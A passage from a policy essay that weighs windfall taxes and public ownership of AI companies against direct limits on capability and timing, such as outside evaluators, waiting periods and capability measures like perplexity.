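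The government would also gain a reason to want AI companies to grow. A safety rule that halved their value would reduce the fund's yearly payments from $350 billion to $175 billion, and voters would notice the loss. But if the shares carried votes, the commissioners could use them to demand that the companies take more care. That power would come from ownership, as the OpenAI nonprofit's did, rather than from a limit on profit.

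O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that a government that acquired shares this way would face intense opposition and might have to compensate the owners. The bill has not become law. Roll Call reported in late June that AI proposals in Congress were not gaining much momentum, and when Anthropic sold its shares in November, no public fund owned half of the company. President Trump hinted in July that AI companies might make some "contribution" to the public but gave few details (Chow 2026, *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*).

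### Limits on capability and timing

In November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits on AI development rather than on profit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would place outside evaluators in the leading companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

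These limits apply when a model becomes dangerous, which may be long before it becomes profitable. A developer can train a very capable model in a year of heavy losses, when a profit limit would have no effect. A law could also hold a company's rivals to the same waiting period, which would address the concern about competition that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

This route also suits the companies' interests. OpenAI's investors had already insisted that it end its cap on returns, and Anthropic was selling shares in the same month that Amodei published his plan. A shared delay would make their investors wait longer, while a profit limit would take part of their return.

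The bills in Congress that Roll Call describes mostly treat money and the pace of AI development as separate problems. The proposed taxes would pay for benefits such as wage security for people who lose their jobs to AI, while another proposal would halt data center construction until Congress passes rules for AI. A legislator who wants to stop construction can do so directly, without having to guess how investors will respond to a tax.

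Direct limits require someone to measure what they limit. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. AI developers would have as much reason to dispute measurements of their models as railways had to dispute valuations of their property, which they argued over with regulators for more than a decade.

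A profit limit might make a waiting period easier to enforce. Suppose a 90-day wait costs a developer $10 billion in profit. If that profit would have been taxed at 80 percent, the owners lose only $2 billion, so they have less reason to lobby against the rule or cheat on it. But the developer's suppliers would still expect to be paid on time.

A windfall tax could also reduce the suspicion that large companies want regulation because it keeps out competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. If evaluators and waiting periods did protect the leading developers from newcomers, those developers' profits would rise, and the tax would return some of the gain to the public. Their support for the rules would then be easier to trust. But neither benefit is available until a developer has excess profits to tax, and Anthropic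 made an operating loss in the quarter before it went public.
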